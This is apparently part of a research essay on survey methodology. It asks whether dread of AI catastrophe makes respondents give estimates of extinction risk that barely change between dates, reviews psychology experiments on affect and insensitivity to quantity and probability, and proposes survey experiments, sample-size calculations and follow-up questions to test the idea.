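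### What worry should do to the numbers

Suppose an answer mixes the respondent's judgment of how likely the event is by the stated date with a number that matches how strongly she dreads it, whatever the date.

answer = (1 − v) × judged probability + v × dread number

Here v is the weight a respondent gives to dread, from 0 (none) to 1 (she reports only her dread). For example, a respondent might judge extinction 4% likely by 2050 and 10% likely by 2100, and have a dread number of 12%.

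| Weight of dread | Answer for 2050 | Answer for 2100 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 10% | 6 points |
| 0.5 | 8% | 11% | 3 points |
| 0.9 | 11.2% | 11.8% | 0.6 points |

If it is roughly right that a flat answer expresses worry, people who dread AI more should give higher answers. Anything that changes their dread should also change their answers, even if they learn nothing new about AI.

Worried people should also give flatter answers, but only if they rely more on their feelings than less worried people do. If the dread number rises from 12% to 20% while its weight stays at 0.5, both answers rise by 4 points and the gap between them stays at 3 points. It seems plausible that worried people do rely more on their feelings, but a survey that found no link between worry and flatness might refute only that assumption, and not the idea that flat answers express worry.

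The prediction for severity is less clear, because people may dread some outcomes more than others. If extinction frightens them more than the death of a tenth of humanity, worry will push the extinction answer up, towards an order violation. But feelings can also weaken as numbers grow. *Scope Insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which people's compassion for children in need fell as soon as more than one child was in danger. If dread works the same way, answers could fall as severity rises for reasons unrelated to likelihood, and respondents would look sensitive to severity. A researcher should therefore ask separately how people feel about each outcome.

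### What the experiments on feeling measured

In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) proposed that feelings have their own effect on decisions about risk, alongside people's assessment of the consequences. Their theory is about decisions, so a person could dread AI and support a ban on it but still give a sober estimate of 1% when asked for a probability.

Most of the evidence that feeling flattens people's responses also concerns decisions, usually about money. The Association for Psychological Science's *Enough Is Enough* describes the best-known experiment, in which people said how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. Some saw cute pictures of the pandas and others saw dots. Those who saw dots offered significantly more for four than for one, but those who saw pictures did not. In another experiment by the same researchers, described in *System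 1 Is Not Scope Insensitive* (Schley, de Langhe and Long, 2020), people said what they would pay for five or ten Madonna CDs. The number of CDs mattered less to people who had just reported their feelings about emotional topics than to people who had just solved numerical problems.

In *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment*, Pham and colleagues (2015) ran a similar experiment with 815 people and sets of five or ten DVDs. Participants first judged pictures of people, food and gadgets, either on qualities that call for feeling, such as attractiveness, or on more practical qualities, such as intelligence.

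| Earlier task | Average offer for five DVDs | Average offer for ten DVDs | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging by feeling | $24.97 | $40.45 | $15.48 |
| Judging practical qualities | $25.48 | $48.64 | $23.16 |

Feeling reduced the response to quantity by a third. If worry had the same effect on probabilities, it would shrink a 6-point gap between two dates to 4 points, so a completely flat answer would need some other cause as well. But dread of extinction may be much stronger than the feelings this task produced.

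In the same experiment, people who had ranked the pictures responded less to quantity than people who had rated them, with a rise of $13.69 compared with $21.34. Pham and colleagues think feelings are better suited to ranking things than to measuring them. A flatter response in a survey isn't by itself a sign of feeling, since a ranking task produced one too.

Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. Feldman and Tam (2021) repeated one from *Music, pandas, and muggers* that compared music books, which people have feelings about, with cash. As in the original, the value of the offer mattered less for the books than for the cash. But this difference accounted for only about 1% of the variation in responses, compared with 2% in the original.

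An experiment more relevant to surveys varied probability instead of quantity. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked 40 people to choose between a kiss from their favourite movie star and $50. The share choosing the kiss was 35% when either prize was certain and 70% when either had only a 1% chance. Their explanation is that people respond less to probability when an outcome stirs their feelings, so the kiss loses less of its appeal than the money when both become unlikely.

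Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. The original result was fragile anyway, because its percentages correspond to 7 and 14 people out of 20, and it would have lost statistical significance if one person had chosen differently. Even a solid result would have been indirect evidence about surveys, because the experimenters told these people the probabilities, whereas survey respondents have to supply them.

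Only two of the findings here concern how people judge a risk. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) studied perceptions of flood risk in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*. Some people read the chance of a flood in one year and others read the chance over a longer period, for example 1% in one year or 26% in 30 years. Both figures describe the same yearly risk, since 1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%, but people who read about the longer period perceived more danger. They may have failed to allow for the period, or they may have responded sensibly to 30 years of exposure. In a separate experiment, people who saw photographs of flooded houses perceived more risk than a control group.

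People's judgments of risk and benefit also seem to affect each other. In a 2000 experiment, telling people that a technology was more beneficial led them to judge it less risky, and vice versa. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two larger studies, covering three technologies, that again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit.

The flood photographs and the benefit experiments suggest that feelings can raise or lower a judged risk. They don't show that feelings make people ignore the date. A rating of danger can also reflect how bad a flood would be, as well as how likely it is. The evidence that feeling flattens responses comes from the experiments on payments and choices, where the effect was partial and didn't always replicate.

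### Measuring worry separately from likelihood

The simplest test is to ask people how worried they are and compare their answers with their probability estimates. A correlation between worry and the level of the estimate would prove little, because someone who has calmly concluded that extinction is 30% likely has good reason to worry.

It helps to ask about feelings without also asking about likelihood, for example "How often do thoughts of an AI catastrophe upset you?" Existing scales weren't built for this. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) combines eight questions into a measure of concern about AI, and people's answers are consistent across the questions (a reliability of 0.87 out of 1). But the questions cover topics such as losing a job to AI, or AI-generated phone calls that trick people into revealing personal information. A person could worry a great deal about these without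 ever thinking about extinction.

The survey should also ask how much people worry about unrelated things, such as flying or illness, because an estimate of AI risk is very unlikely to make someone afraid of flying. If people who worry more in general also give higher and flatter answers about AI, it is much harder to argue that the estimates caused the worry.

A random half of the respondents should get the worry questions before the probability questions, and the other half after. People who have just typed 10% may report a level of worry that fits it, and people who have just described their worry may type a higher number than they otherwise would. If the estimates are higher or flatter when the worry questions come first, that would be evidence for the worry account, because bringing the feeling to mind was enough to change them.

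When comparing worried and calm people, the answer for 2050 as a share of the answer for 2100 is a better measure of flatness than the raw gap between the two answers. Someone who gives 0.5% for 2100 can't have a gap of more than half a point without breaking the order rule, but someone who gives 20% can. Raw gaps may therefore be larger among worried people even if worry flattens answers. The share was 40% in the first row of the table of mixed answers above and 95% in the last. It can't be calculated for people who answer zero for 2100, so the researcher should report them separately.

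Knowledge of AI safety could affect both how worried experts are and the estimates they give. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had limited exposure to the field's basic concepts. An expert who knows these concepts may be more worried because of them, and may also have a firmer view of when the danger would come. The survey should ask respondents how familiar they are with the concepts, and compare worried and calm respondents with similar knowledge.

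### Frightening words and two dates

Because worry and beliefs are so entangled, an experiment that changes people's feelings is more convincing than a correlation. The panda experiment provides the model. It crossed pictures or dots with one panda or four, and a survey can cross frightening or plain wording with 2050 or 2100. Each respondent answers one of the four versions. The means in this table are invented:

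| | By 2050 | By 2100 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 8% | 14% | 6 points |
| Frightening wording | 15% | 16% | 1 point |

The frightening wording raises both answers, but the drop in the rise between dates, from 6 points to 1, matters most for the worry account. This 5-point difference between the rises is the interaction. If the frightening version had produced 12% and 18% instead, it would have raised the estimates without flattening them, and worry would explain some of their level but not their insensitivity to the date.

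The frightening wording must not contain information that the plain wording lacks. A description of rogue AI systems seizing power plants would suggest a mechanism, and AI researchers gave higher estimates when the question mentioned loss of control. Describing things that are true of any extinction is safer. The frightening version could say, "Picture silent streets, empty schools, and nobody left to remember your family." The plain version could say, "The number of people alive would be zero, and there would be no further births." A small pilot can check that the frightening version upsets people more and doesn't make them imagine a different cause. Severity is harder to test this way, because a text about silent streets doesn't fit a disaster that most people survive.

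An interaction takes many people to detect, since it compares two differences, each with its own error. With the standard deviation of 23 points from the survey of AI researchers and 80% power:

people per version = 4 × 7.85 × 23² / interaction²

Detecting an interaction of 5 points takes about 665 people per version, or 2,660 in all. If frightening wording weakened the response to the date by only a third, as in the DVD experiment, a 6-point rise would become a 4-point one, and detecting that 2-point interaction would take about 16,600 people. Giving each person one wording but both dates would reduce this to about 1,660 if the two answers correlate at 0.8. However, seeing both dates reminds people that the date matters.

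A null result would also be ambiguous. If the answers are already flat with the plain wording, frightening people more can't make them much flatter. "AI kills everyone" may be alarming enough however it is worded. The researcher then needs a version that makes people less afraid. One option, based on the work on risks and benefits, is to have half the respondents read a paragraph about AI helping doctors choose antibiotics, and the other half a paragraph of the same length about AI helping hospitals with billing. Neither would mention extinction. If the medical paragraph lowers the estimates and widens the gap between those for different dates, that would be good evidence that dread had been raising and flattening them.

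When people see several dates, worry might not produce flat answers. Schley and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments showed each person only one quantity, and they argue that quick, intuitive judgment registers the order of quantities but not the distance between them. A respondent who judges this way might answer 2%, 5% and 8% for 2030, 2040 and 2100 because the dates get later, and give the same three numbers if the middle date were 2090. A survey can test for this by randomly varying the middle date. If the average answer for 2090 is no higher than the one for 2040, people are responding to the order of the dates and not to the years between them. This wouldn't show that they are worried, but testing each middle date with both wordings would show whether fear makes people less sensitive to the years between dates.

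No published study seems to have run any of these experiments on AI risk by early December 2026. The closest is Kestin and Soares's before-and-after survey, in which estimates rose after a talk on the subject. But the talk could have persuaded people as well as alarmed them, and the question had no date and only one level of severity. Before the talk, the audience's mean estimate was already 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. Worry could be part of the reason, but Kestin and Soares suggest other possible causes, such as the self-selected audience and more than two years of AI progress between the researchers' survey and theirs.

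### Asking people why

A much cheaper approach is to show people their two equal answers at the end of the survey and ask for the reason. Some respondents should first explain in their own words, because a list may suggest reasons they hadn't thought of. The list itself, in random order, could include:

- If it happens, it will happen early.
- The later date is a little more likely, but I rounded.
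- I didn't think about the date.
- I had no real idea, so I picked a number that seemed reasonable.
- The number shows how worried I am.
- Another reason (please explain).

If people gave the same answer at two levels of severity, the survey would change the first reason to "Any such disaster would end in extinction" and mention the number of deaths in the third. People who answered zero both times need a separate option, "I don't think AI could do this".

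People don't always know why they gave an answer, and some will choose whichever reason sounds most sensible. Few are likely to choose worry, since it may be awkward to admit that the probability they gave expressed a feeling.

The more reasonable explanations for a flat answer can be checked against the respondent's other answers. Someone who says extinction would happen early should answer close to zero to the sample questionnaire's question about the risk after 2050. If she answers 5%, she probably picked her reason from the list and didn't have it in mind when she gave her estimates. Someone who says any such disaster would end in extinction should answer close to 100% when asked, "If AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, how likely is the final total to be everyone?"

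A reason that passes its check explains why a respondent's answers are flat. She may still be worried, since a person who expects an early catastrophe may well be frightened by it. But only the remaining flat answers still need to be explained by worry, and the researcher can test whether those come from the more worried respondents.
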